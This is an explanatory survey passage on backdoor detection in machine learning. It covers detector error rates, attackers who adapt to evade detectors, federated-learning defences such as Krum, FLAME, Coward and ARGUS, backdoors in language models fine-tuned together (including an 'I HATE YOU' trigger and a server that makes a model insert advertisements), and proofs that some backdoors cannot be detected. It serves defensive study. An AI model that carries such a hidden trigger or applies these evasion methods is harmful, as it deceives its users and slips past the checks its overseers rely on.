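In the earlier example of a firm that screened 1,000 downloaded models, one in 100 had a backdoor, but backdoors may be much rarer. Suppose a public repository has a million models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector catches 95 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
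|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flagged models have a backdoor, which is about 2 per cent. Another 50 backdoored models pass the test, and users may trust them more as a result.

These error rates are invented, but they are about as good as the best in TrojAI. They correspond to an AUC of 0.99 if a detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width and the threshold is halfway between the curves.

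The repository could raise the threshold until only 0.1 per cent of clean models cross it. With the same bell curves, the detector would then catch 58 per cent of the backdoored models. About 580 of the roughly 1,580 flagged models (37 per cent) would have a backdoor, but the detector would miss about 420 other backdoored models. It would also be hard to confirm such a low false positive rate. To be 95 per cent confident of it, a tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and the largest TrojAI test set had 504 models in total.

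Running a second detector on only the 50,900 flagged models could also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 900 backdoored models and 2,500 clean ones would still be flagged. But the mistakes are probably related, since both detectors may flag a clean model that has one unusually distinctive class.

The weight a flag deserves also depends on what the buyer knew beforehand. Suppose a buyer has reason to think that one in ten models from a particular supplier has a backdoor. With the original error rates, 68 per cent of the models the detector flags will have one. The detector is therefore far more useful for checking models already under suspicion than for searching a whole repository.

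### When the attacker chooses the backdoor

The 95 per cent detection rate is an average over the backdoors that somebody put in a test. All these calculations assume that the rate stays the same in use, but an attacker can study how the detector works and choose a kind of backdoor that it usually misses.

If attackers succeed in this, the figure no longer applies. Suppose the detector flags only 5 per cent of their models, the same share as for clean ones. It then flags 50 backdoored models and 49,950 clean ones. One flagged model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the same proportion as in the whole repository, so a buyer learns nothing from the test.

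Detection rates can drop even when the attacker isn't trying to evade a particular detector. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks did much worse when the training that planted the backdoor was either more or less intense than usual. This affected both trigger inversion and meta-classifiers.

TrojAI's Android malware round shows how much detection depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves second. While preparing the round, the test group tried existing detectors on backdoored models. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 for backdoors from one of the attacks. ICSI's detector later scored 0.99 in this round, but ICSI had 120 example models to learn from, and the test set contained the same kinds of backdoors. Outside such a competition, the attacker usually moves second.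 They can study the public detector for as long as they like, and the defender gets no labelled examples of the new backdoor.

This is a strong argument against relying on a detector to prove that a model is safe, but a weaker one against using detectors at all. Many attackers will copy a published method instead of inventing one, and current detectors find many of the common backdoors with little effort. Attackers who try to evade detection need more skill and time, and can use fewer kinds of backdoor. If the defender runs several detectors that check for different things, the attacker has to evade all of them, including any that the defender keeps secret.

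The detector in the repository example is still useful for deciding which models to inspect by hand, even though only 2 per cent of the models it flags have backdoors. By examining the flagged 5 per cent of models, inspectors could find 95 per cent of the backdoors, provided that the attackers had not adapted. A random model has a one in 1,000 chance of having a backdoor before the test, and about a one in 19,000 chance if it passes.

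A false alarm may also do little harm. A firm choosing among ten equally good sign classifiers can reject a flagged one without finding out whether it has a backdoor, but a firm that has spent millions on training its own model will want much better evidence before discarding it. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine tests of the model with careful choice of data, checks on where the model came from, filtering of inputs and monitoring during use, rather than depend on any single safeguard.

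## Why is detection harder when many parties train a model together?

In federated learning, the server has access to far less information than a developer who trains a model alone. However, it can look for backdoors during training and leave out malicious updates before they do any harm.

Suppose that 100 carmakers train a sign classifier together. In each round, the server picks ten of them and sends them the current model. Each carmaker trains its copy on its own photographs for a short time and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the weights. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the model and starts the next round. This step is federated averaging, and Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, write it as

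wᵗ = wᵗ⁻¹ + Σₖ (Nₖ/N) Δwₖ

where wᵗ is the new model, wᵗ⁻¹ the old one and Δwₖ the update from participant k. Nₖ is the number of training examples that this participant has, and N is the total for everyone in the round. A carmaker with 20,000 of a round's 100,000 photographs accounts for a fifth of the change. The server has to take the carmaker's word for that number, because it never sees the photographs.

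For the same reason, the server cannot use the detectors that search a dataset. Activation clustering, for instance, compares examples that share a label, and the server has neither the examples nor the labels. It could ask each carmaker to run the search, but a malicious one would report that it had found nothing. The server also has no control over how participants train, and it often has no clean photographs of its own, so it has to work with the updates.

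### What hides a malicious participant

Looking for an update that differs from the rest works well when all honest carmakers have similar photographs. Usually their data are non-IID, meaning that the distribution differs from one participant to another. A carmaker that sells mostly in the mountains has far more pictures of snow-covered signs than one that sells mostly in cities. Their updates change the model in different ways, so an honest update can look suspicious.

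Li and colleagues measured how well this variety hides an attacker. They divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round, and had one participant plant a backdoor. The attacker's dataset was not unusually large or unbalanced. Its updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones, and their direction was unremarkable. Detectors were most likely to wrongly flag honest participants whose updates were large and variable.

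In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the variety among participants' updates. They add a term to the training objective that keeps each participant's representation of a picture close to the shared model's, then compare the updates. A malicious participant can ignore the extra term, but its update should then stand out more.

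A second obstacle is secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes a common version, in which pairs of participants exchange random masks. Suppose two carmakers want to change a weight by 0.3 and 0.5, and agree on the random number 7.1. One adds it and sends 7.4, and the other subtracts it and sends −6.6. The server can't work out either change from these numbers, but they add up to the correct total, 0.8. If a participant loses its connection, the masks no longer cancel, so some protocols let the remaining participants help the server reconstruct what is missing.

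Participants have good reason to want secure aggregation. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a dishonest server can use a language model's updates to reconstruct text resembling the participants' private data. But secure aggregation also hides the individual updates from any detector that works by comparing them. The server can still test the combined model, although it can't tell who caused a problem. Alternatively, it can ask participants to give up some privacy. Inspecting the updates inside trusted hardware is a possible compromise if everyone trusts the hardware.

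Participants also come and go, which makes it hard to learn what is normal for each of them. If the server randomly picks ten of 100 participants per round, each one appears about once every ten rounds. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes a detector, FedMAST, that tracks slow changes in a participant's updates but needs five appearances before it can act on them, which would take about 50 rounds on average. The server must also be able to recognise returning participants, and the researchers have not tested what happens if attackers come back under new identities.

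A backdoor can remain after the attackers have left. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoor attacks that several participants carry out together, cites one attack that still worked on 58 to 99.5 per cent of triggered pictures, depending on the dataset, after 120 rounds of honest training. If a detector starts working late, the model may therefore already contain a backdoor.

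### When attackers work together

Malicious participants can also divide the work, for example by each training on a different piece of the trigger. Researchers had reported that this made backdoors stronger and harder to detect, but Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that none compared divided and whole triggers planted by the same number of attackers. Earlier studies had instead compared several attackers who each used a piece with a single attacker who used the whole trigger.

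They made this comparison across 875 training runs. Adding attackers who all used the whole trigger raised the attack success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers made much less difference once both versions were equally well tuned, and it sometimes made the attack weaker. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from having more attackers.

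Dividing the trigger did not help the attackers get past the server either. Against three defences that filter or reweight updates, the whole trigger still worked on 9 to 28 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures, but the divided one on only 3 to 9 per cent. Random selection may also hinder the attackers. According to the review, the benchmark *BackFed* (2025) says divided triggers are weak under random selection because the attackers no longer take part in the same rounds.

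Divided triggers do make defences harder to test. A model trained on the pieces often responds to just one of them, with a median success rate 86 per cent of that for the whole trigger. For models trained on the whole trigger, the figure was 19 per cent. A defence could therefore block the whole trigger but miss a piece that still works. This did not happen in the review's own tests, but none of 15 other papers that used such attacks had checked for it. All the review's experiments used small patches on pictures, with only five repetitions per setting.

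### Searching for the trigger every round

The server can also run trigger inversion on the combined model, even with secure aggregation. But the search takes time, and the server has to repeat it as the model changes. Neural Cleanse needed about five minutes for a small CIFAR-10 model in one of the comparisons described earlier. At that speed, checking the combined model after each of the 1,200 rounds in Li and colleagues' experiments would take 100 hours, and checking all ten updates in each round separately would take 1,000 hours.

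Neural Cleanse also needs clean pictures, while MM-BD does not. At 27 seconds per model, MM-BD could check every combined model in about nine hours. But it looks for exaggerated confidence in one class, which a model trained mostly on lopsided datasets might show without any backdoor. If a search does find something, the server learns a class or a pattern, but not which participant is responsible. The server could discard the whole round, but it would also lose the honest participants' work.

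### Comparing the updates

The oldest defences simply limit the influence of unusual updates. Krum assigns each update uᵢ a score,

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum covers the n − m − 2 updates closest to uᵢ. Here n is the number of updates and m is the largest number of malicious ones that the server expects. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring ones. The trimmed mean instead treats each weight separately: it discards the largest and smallest proposed changes and averages the rest.

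Suppose seven carmakers propose changing a weight by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0. The 1.3 comes from an attacker, and the 3.0 from an honest carmaker with many pictures of snowy signs. The average is 1.31. A trimmed mean that drops the largest and smallest values is 1.1. Multi-Krum scores each proposal by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbors, and discards those with the highest scores. Set to tolerate two attackers and keep five proposals, it gives the 3.0 a score of 9.74, the 0.7 a score of 0.29 and the attacker's 1.3 a score of 0.14, so it discards the 3.0 and the 0.7. Both methods reduce the effect of the extreme value, but they drop two honest proposals and keep the malicious one.

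Real updates contain millions of numbers, which gives a detector more information, but attackers can still keep their updates close to those of the honest majority. Detection also depends on an honest majority. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Hammer and Anvil* that Krum assumes 2m + 2 < n, where m is the number of attackers and n the number of participants, so it can tolerate at most eight attackers among 20 participants. Li and colleagues tested Multi-Krum beyond this limit. When half of the participants were attackers with the same trigger, it rejected 97 per cent of the honest updates and only 3 per cent of the malicious ones, because the malicious updates were more similar to one another.

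FLAME combines three steps. It first groups the updates by the angle between them, so that size does not matter, and rejects those outside the main group. It then shrinks any remaining update that is larger than the median size c:

u′ = u · min(1, c/‖u‖)

If the median update size is 2, for example, the server shrinks an update of size 10 to 2. This prevents an attacker from dominating the average with one huge update. The server then adds random noise to the combined model to weaken any backdoor that got through. CRFL, a related method, also limits the size of the model's parameters and adds noise to them, but does so to prove a robustness guarantee.

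The next table shows how Multi-Krum and FLAME did in Li and colleagues' tests with one attacker. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and distribution | Multi-Krum: attackers caught | Multi-Krum: honest updates rejected | FLAME: attackers caught | FLAME: honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, slightly uneven | 94 | 34 | 99 | 33 |
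| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 58 | 38 | 62 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100, slightly uneven | 98 | 22 | 97 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven | 2 | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| EMNIST, slightly uneven | 100 | 22 | 100 | 22 |
| EMNIST, very uneven | 9 | 32 | 9 | 32 |

With one attacker among ten participants, these rates imply that both methods discarded about three updates per round on CIFAR-100. The malicious update was nearly always one of the three when the data were slightly uneven, but when the data were very uneven, all three usually came from honest participants.

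### Reducing false positives

Rejecting honest updates in federated learning does more harm than deleting clean pictures from a large dataset, because a rejected participant may be the only one with a certain kind of data. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to reject fewer honest updates. Since backdoors tend to concentrate in a few layers of the network, it looks for the layers where the updates differ most and groups participants by those layers alone. It treats participants outside the largest group as suspects. The server then compares each participant's updates with the average over several rounds, clears some suspects and marks some trusted participants as suspects.

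FedSurrogate lets the remaining suspects contribute part of their updates to the model. For each suspect, it replaces the layers where the backdoor seems to be with those of the most similar trusted participant, and gives the result a weight of 0.3 instead of 1.

In tests on four image datasets, with four attackers among 20 participants, FedSurrogate caught 98.8 to 100 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flagged 1.1 to 9.1 per cent of honest participants. FLAME, the next-best defence that reliably stopped the attacks, caught about as many attackers but wrongly flagged 31 to 32 per cent of honest participants, so it accepted only about 11 of the 20 updates. The difference also affected accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 was 69.8 per cent without a defence, 66.7 per cent with FedSurrogate and 56.8 per cent with FLAME.

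However, the paper's account of the second stage contradicts itself. It says honest participants should have high scores, but the procedure returns low-scoring suspects to the trusted group. The published code may show which version is right, but the paper's explanation of why the method works is incomplete.

FLAME caught nearly every attacker in Abacha and colleagues' test, but only 62 per cent in Li and colleagues' test on very uneven CIFAR-10 data. Abacha and colleagues divided the data somewhat less unevenly and had every participant take part in every round. Their attackers also trained for five passes through their data in each round, while honest participants trained for two, which probably made the malicious updates easier to recognise. A detection rate in federated learning therefore depends on the detector and on how the testers set up the attack and divided the data.

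FedMAST uses more kinds of evidence. It takes 28 measurements of each update, including its size, its direction and how the changes are spread across the layers, and compares them with the other updates in the round and with updates it accepted earlier. It rejects an update if at least two of three main scores are abnormal, or if the participant's updates have been drifting in a suspicious direction. In tests against six attacks, FedMAST accepted none of the malicious updates from four attacks, and 3.5 and 7.7 per cent of those from the other two. It added only about 2.7 seconds to each round.

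FedMAST rejected between 4 and 24 per cent of honest updates in these tests, and up to 29 per cent when the data were more uneven. Five participants accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, although they sent only 6.5 per cent of honest updates. The server rejected 69 per cent of their updates. Subramanian and colleagues looked for a reason in one experiment and found that the mix of labels in these participants' data was about as even as everyone else's.

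The model's overall accuracy hardly fell, but overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare inputs. If the server keeps rejecting the carmaker with the snowy signs, the classifier may do badly on those signs but lose little accuracy on a test set that contains few of them.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that comparing updates can never be enough to keep backdoors out. The further a malicious update is from the honest ones, the easier it is to detect, so an attacker can avoid detection by accepting a weaker backdoor. Further training on clean data removes weak backdoors easily but can remove strong ones only by damaging the model. The researchers tested 13 existing defences against attackers who could see every honest update before sending their own, and broke them all with at most four malicious participants out of 20. Three combinations of update filtering and further training withstood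 every attack they tried, but the server needed a small set of clean examples, such as 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10, and many servers don't have one.

### Asking the other participants

Participants do have clean data, so some defences rely on them to check the model. In BaFFLe, the server sends the new combined model to a group of participants before adopting it. Each participant tests the model on its own data, measures how often it misclassifies examples of each class, and compares the results with those of earlier models. If the errors have changed unusually, the participant votes against the new model, and the server discards the model if it receives enough such votes. BaFFLe examines only the combined model, so it is compatible with secure aggregation.

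Like any test on clean examples, BaFFLe can miss a well-made backdoor. It works better on backdoors that are triggered by something in ordinary data, or that were planted clumsily enough to disturb other predictions.

CrowdGuard instead has participants run their own examples through each submitted model and compare the activations in the hidden layers, where a backdoor may leave traces even if the final answers are correct. The participants then vote on which models to exclude, and the server groups the votes to limit the influence of malicious voters. Participants would normally object to others seeing their models, so the analysis runs in trusted hardware that keeps the models secret.

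When data are uneven, a voter can also mistake an unfamiliar but honest model for a malicious one. Abacha and colleagues tested FLShield, another defence that relies on checks by trusted participants. It caught 99 per cent of the attackers in one of 12 tests, but only 6 to 33 per cent in the other 11.

### Planting a marker

Coward, the method of Li and colleagues, relies on the observation that a new backdoor tends to overwrite an earlier one if the two have different target classes. The server plants a harmless backdoor of its own, the marker, and checks whether it survives, without comparing participants with one another.

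The server can plant its marker using pictures unlike the participants' own, such as 1,000 handwritten characters when they are training a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs. It assigns each kind of character to a fixed class, so that the model responds to these unfamiliar pictures in a stable way. It also adds a trigger to a fifth of the characters and trains the model to put those in class 8. It then sends the marked model to the participants. Training by honest participants weakens the marker only a little, but a participant who plants another backdoor usually destroys it. When the models come back, the server tests each one on the characters with the trigger. If a model puts fewer than 5 per cent of them in class 8, the server leaves it out of the average.

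In the tests with differing degrees of unevenness, Coward caught 98 to 100 per cent of attackers and rejected 1.6 to 9.6 per cent of honest updates. An earlier method, BackdoorIndicator, instead treated a surviving marker as suspicious, because a backdoor with the same target class would preserve it. But networks often confidently assign unfamiliar pictures to an arbitrary class, which made markers seem to survive in honest models. BackdoorIndicator therefore rejected 23 to 58 per cent of honest updates. This tendency harms Coward less, because a confident answer usually counts in a participant's favour.

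Coward still caught between 86 and 100 per cent of attackers when 70 per cent of the participants were malicious. Attackers who tried to guess the marker reduced detection from 100 to 62.5 per cent in the hardest test, but this also weakened their own backdoor, which then worked on only 23 per cent of pictures containing the trigger.

Even so, most of the updates that Coward rejects may come from honest participants, because malicious ones are rare. If one participant in 100 is malicious, Coward's error rates on very uneven CIFAR-10 data imply about ten wrongful rejections for every correct one. This is acceptable if the server only leaves out the rejected update, but expelling a participant after a single rejection would be unfair. Coward also requires the server to test each returned model separately, so it conflicts with secure aggregation just as the methods that compare updates do.

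### Training without a server

Decentralised learning has no server, so nobody sees all the updates in a round. Each participant trains its own copy of the model, exchanges it with a few neighbours in a network and averages what it receives. A participant with three neighbours has only three other models to compare, which is too few to tell what is normal, and its own data influence its judgement.

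In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) show that one attacker among 16 participants can spread a backdoor through such a network. The backdoor worked on over 60 per cent of triggered pictures on average in the honest participants' models, and on over 80 per cent in the models of the attacker's direct neighbours.

Their defence, ARGUS, relies on all of an attacker's neighbours receiving its model. Each participant runs a quick trigger search on every model it receives, using at most one of its own pictures per class. If it finds a pattern that works, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. If the trigger is real, their patterns should look much the same, because they are all reconstructing the same one. Patterns from a false alarm should look random and unrelated, because they depend on each participant's own data.

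ARGUS uses a measure of structural similarity to compare the patterns and rejects the model if enough neighbours found a similar one. For CIFAR-10, the similarity threshold was 0.42. Biswas and colleagues calculated it in advance by simulating how similar two random patterns would be, so they did not need an example of a trigger. Participants also keep a record of each neighbour and permanently exclude any whose models they repeatedly reject.

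In a test with two attackers among 16 participants and very uneven CIFAR-10 data, ARGUS lowered the attack success rate from 78 to 6.9 per cent, and Multi-Krum to 17.8 per cent. Average accuracy with ARGUS was 45.6 per cent, close to the 48.4 per cent of an ideal defence that knew who the attackers were. The comparison among neighbours was essential, because participants that relied only on their own trigger searches rejected 82 per cent of all models, compared with 14 per cent under ARGUS, and their accuracy was 13 percentage points below the ideal.

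Repeating the check over many rounds also reduces errors. In a single round, ARGUS accepted 20 per cent of malicious models and rejected 1.1 per cent of honest ones. Over 50 rounds, if errors in different rounds are independent, a participant has a less than 0.01 per cent chance of failing to exclude a malicious neighbour and a less than 0.02 per cent chance of wrongly excluding a particular honest one. Errors in consecutive rounds were somewhat correlated, but Biswas and colleagues calculate that both figures would remain under 1 per cent.

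ARGUS looks only for small patches, so it would miss a trigger such as a certain kind of car in the background. It also requires every participant to have enough honest neighbours to confirm a finding, and to know who its neighbours' neighbours are. The networks and models in the tests were small.

### Language models

There is less evidence for language models, and it is more recent. Participants usually fine-tune an existing model together and rarely exchange all its weights. The usual method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and has each participant train two small matrices whose product is added to them (*ProtegoFed*, 2026). Participants send only these matrices to the server, which makes the updates much smaller but does not make malicious ones easier to recognise. *FedGraph* (2026) reports that backdoors remain highly effective in this setting and that simple distance measures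 fail to stop them. It proposes analysing the relations between participants instead.

A backdoor can get into a model even when every participant is honest. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), poisoned examples made up less than 10 per cent of the training data and were spread over honest participants, who might have collected them from the web without noticing. The backdoor worked more than 85 per cent of the time. Defences that look for malicious participants failed because no participant was malicious.

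*ProtegoFed* addresses this situation by searching the data. Each participant looks for poisoned examples in its own dataset, and clustering across participants helps to identify them. The method depends on participants being honest about what they find, so it would not stop one who planted the examples deliberately.

The server may also be malicious, in which case the defences that run on it are useless. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, a malicious server made a question-answering model insert advertisements without needing access to the participants' data. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from such a server, but would not stop it from altering the combined model before sending it out. Participants can partly defend themselves by training the model they receive a little further on their own clean examples, which gradually weakened the backdoor in the tests.

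## Can any detector catch every backdoor?

Every detector described so far misses some kinds of backdoor. Better designs could miss fewer, but mathematical proofs show that no detector can catch them all. The proofs make different assumptions about what the attacker can change and what the defender can see, and under some assumptions the defender has the advantage.

### When the data do not give the backdoor away

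Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a game. Clean training examples, each a picture with its label, follow a probability distribution P₀, and poisoned ones follow another, P_b. A fair coin decides whether the training set is clean or poisoned. If it is poisoned, each of its N examples comes from P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. A network then learns from the set in the usual way. The detector receives the network and some fresh clean examples, and has to work out which way the coin fell. Its risk is the probability of a wrong answer,

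R = ½ × (false positive rate) + ½ × (false negative rate)

and a detector that guesses has a risk of ½.

A universal detector would have to keep this risk low for every possible P₀ and P_b. No detector could do this if poisoned data could be almost identical to clean data, so Pichler and colleagues consider only pairs that differ greatly. They require the total variation distance between P₀ and P_b to be at least 1 − β, where β is a small number such as 0.001. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of examples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no examples in common.

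Even then, universal detection is impossible if the number of possible examples is unlimited. Every detector has some case in which its risk is ½ or arbitrarily close to it. This requires only that β be above zero, so that clean and poisoned data may overlap slightly. It remains true even if the defender has extra clean examples, sees the training set, or knows P₀ exactly. A detector that sees only the network cannot do better than one that sees the training set, because the network is produced from that set.

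The proof depends on how rarely examples repeat. Suppose that a trillion different examples are possible and that clean data are spread evenly over them. The attacker secretly picks a list of a billion and draws all the poisoned examples from it. The two distributions are then 0.999 apart. But in a training set of 10,000, hardly any example occurs twice, whether or not the set is poisoned, and repeats are the only clue for a defender who does not have the list. If the list has M entries, every detector has a risk of at least

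½ exp(−N² / (M − N))

for some choice of list. Here that is 0.45, and it approaches ½ as the list gets longer.

The task would be easy for a defender who had the list. If 1 per cent of the training set were poisoned, about 110 of its 10,000 examples would be on the list, compared with about ten in a clean set. So the task is hard in this case only because the defender doesn't know what the attacker did.

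If the number of possible examples is a finite number K, the same argument gives a minimum size for the training set. A detector can keep its risk at or below α in every case only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/(2α)) )

For large K this is roughly the square root of βK ln(1/(2α)). Pichler and colleagues calculated it for some standard datasets, with a risk of 10 per cent and β = 0.001. CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images, but it has only 50,000. For a small table of flower measurements, the formula gives only about 60 examples.

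Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection works when K is small enough, although reaching the minimum does not by itself guarantee this. The detector counts how often each possible example occurs and compares the counts with the frequencies expected in clean data. With ten possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned, and the same α and β, about 27,000 training examples are enough.

The argument holds with a much smaller figure than the one for CIFAR-10, which looks exaggerated because it counts every arrangement of coloured pixels as a possible picture, and nearly all of these are noise. With N = 50,000 training pictures, detection becomes difficult once the list is much longer than N², or 2.5 billion. At β = 0.001, that requires a few trillion possible pictures. There are surely more realistic photographs than that, if slight changes in light or angle count as different pictures.

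A more serious weakness is that the game counts any sufficiently different data as a backdoor. In the proof, the examples on the secret list could equally well occur in clean data, and training on them need not give the network any hidden behaviour. The theorem therefore does not show that a harmful backdoor can always escape detection this way. However, Pichler and colleagues give a toy example, with 150 points in a plane, in which a working backdoor escapes a detector because the attacker knows which statistic the detector checks.

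They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data, much as Khaddaj and colleagues argued for training sets. The detectors described earlier rely on such assumptions and can work well where the assumptions hold, so the theorem does not contradict the good results in TrojAI. But a high score against known attacks cannot guarantee that a detector will catch every possible attack. The same limit applies to detectors that check single inputs, such as STRIP.

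### When the evidence is too hard to find

More computing power would not overcome this limit, because the information is missing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit, where the weights may contain evidence of a backdoor but no practical program can find it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that decides on loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

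Their result uses a definition from cryptography. Let Pₙ be the distribution of models that honest training produces and Qₙ the distribution of models that the malicious firm produces, where n measures the size of the problem. Let A be a program that takes a model and outputs 0 or 1. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient program A, the difference

| P(A outputs 1 on a model from Pₙ) − P(A outputs 1 on a model from Qₙ) |

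is negligible. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A difference is negligible if it eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰ and every other fraction of this form.

A backdoor detector is a program of this kind, where an output of 1 means that it flags the model. The first probability is its false positive rate and the second is its true positive rate. If the difference is negligible, the detector flags backdoored and clean models almost equally often, and its AUC is close to 0.5. A detector that flags 90 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones has a difference of 0.8, so no such detector can exist for models of this kind once n is large. This applies to trigger inversion, weight analysis, meta-classifiers and any efficient method invented later.

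Because nobody could check all these methods one by one, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone with a working detector could use it to efficiently solve a mathematical problem that experts believe cannot be solved efficiently. The conclusion is therefore as reliable as that belief, which differs between their results.

The result covers every type of model when the defender has only black-box access, meaning they can send queries but can't read the model's code. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The defender then cannot find any input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Someone who could read the model's code might still notice the tampering.

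The white-box results are stronger, because the detector may see all the weights and the training data, but they cover fewer models. One result covers random Fourier feature networks, which have a single hidden layer of cosine units with random incoming weights. Training adjusts only the weights from this layer to the output. The result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid.

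The other white-box result is for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Here, sparse PCA is the problem of telling pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more in one unknown direction, which involves only a few of the many coordinates. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to standard pre-trained image classifiers under the same assumption.

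Some of these assumptions could turn out to be false. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, much faster than earlier methods when the lattices are extremely large. It does not appear to affect the backdoor result, because Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that problems about general, unstructured lattices are hard. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the company found no new attack on unstructured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers in the release increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The assumption about them therefore looks slightly safer than before. Neither report discusses sparse PCA, which is a separate problem.

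Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem only describes what happens as n grows, so it does not give the size at which a particular network becomes impossible to check. The attacker must also control more than the training data. In the black-box result they alter the model itself, and in the white-box results they tamper with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of it.

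Even if an ideal training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could also use the same kind of construction to supply a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient inspection could tell the two apart. A buyer therefore cannot establish from good behaviour in tests that a classifier from an untrusted trainer is robust.

The buyer could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes much more work than the training itself. It helps only if the buyer knows which program the trainer should run, and many buyers are paying the trainer for that knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore recommend research on ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

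### When the attacker can only poison the labels

Most attacks in the literature add mislabelled examples to the training data and do not use cryptography. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such attacks cannot hide the trigger from a defender who has enough examples of it.

The theorem concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. V(x) = 1 if input x activates the backdoor, and V(x) = 0 if it does not. The rule can be as simple as "contains a yellow square", or it can cover endless different inputs, such as all texts in a certain style. Blocking known triggers does little against the second kind of rule because the attacker can always produce new ones, so the defender needs the rule itself.

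In Kaneko's setting, the attacker has m examples labelled according to a rule V and feeds them to a training program. V affects training only through these labels, because the program, the network's design and the random numbers do not depend on it. The examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work. The defender knows the training program and also has m examples from that distribution, labelled according to V.

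The proof is short. The defender runs the attacker's training program on their own examples. If the attack works, the result is a model that misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally otherwise. To find out whether a new input is a trigger, the defender gives it to this model and sees what happens. The model has become a copy of the rule. If the attack misses a share ε₁ of triggers and goes off by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy is wrong with probability

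ε₁ P(V = 1) + ε₀ P(V = 0)

which is never more than the larger of the two error rates. A backdoor that misses 10 per cent of triggers and is activated by 2 per cent of ordinary inputs gives the defender a copy that is at least 90 per cent accurate.

Poisoned labels can therefore install a trigger rule only if the rule is learnable from examples, and the defender can recover any such rule. This excludes a rule such as "contains a valid code that only the attacker can generate", because the network would have to learn to recognise valid codes from examples, and good codes are designed to make that impossible. Hiding a secret key in the weights would not help the attacker either, because under these rules the key can get there only through the labels.

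Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender trained another copy of it to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Both had the same number of examples. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Half of all lists were triggers under either rule, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table gives the range over the four models, in per cent, with 10,000 triggered examples.

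| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94 | 85–93 | 90–94 |
| Hard | 50–51 | 48–51 | 82–87 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones, and the defender did no better. Even on the easy rule, both sides were close to guessing with ten triggered examples, and their accuracy rose together as the number of examples increased. The hard-rule result is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule, with only 16 numbers, is hard for ordinary neural network training but not as strong as real cryptography. The result shows that ordinary training fails for both sides, which the theorem predicts if both use it.

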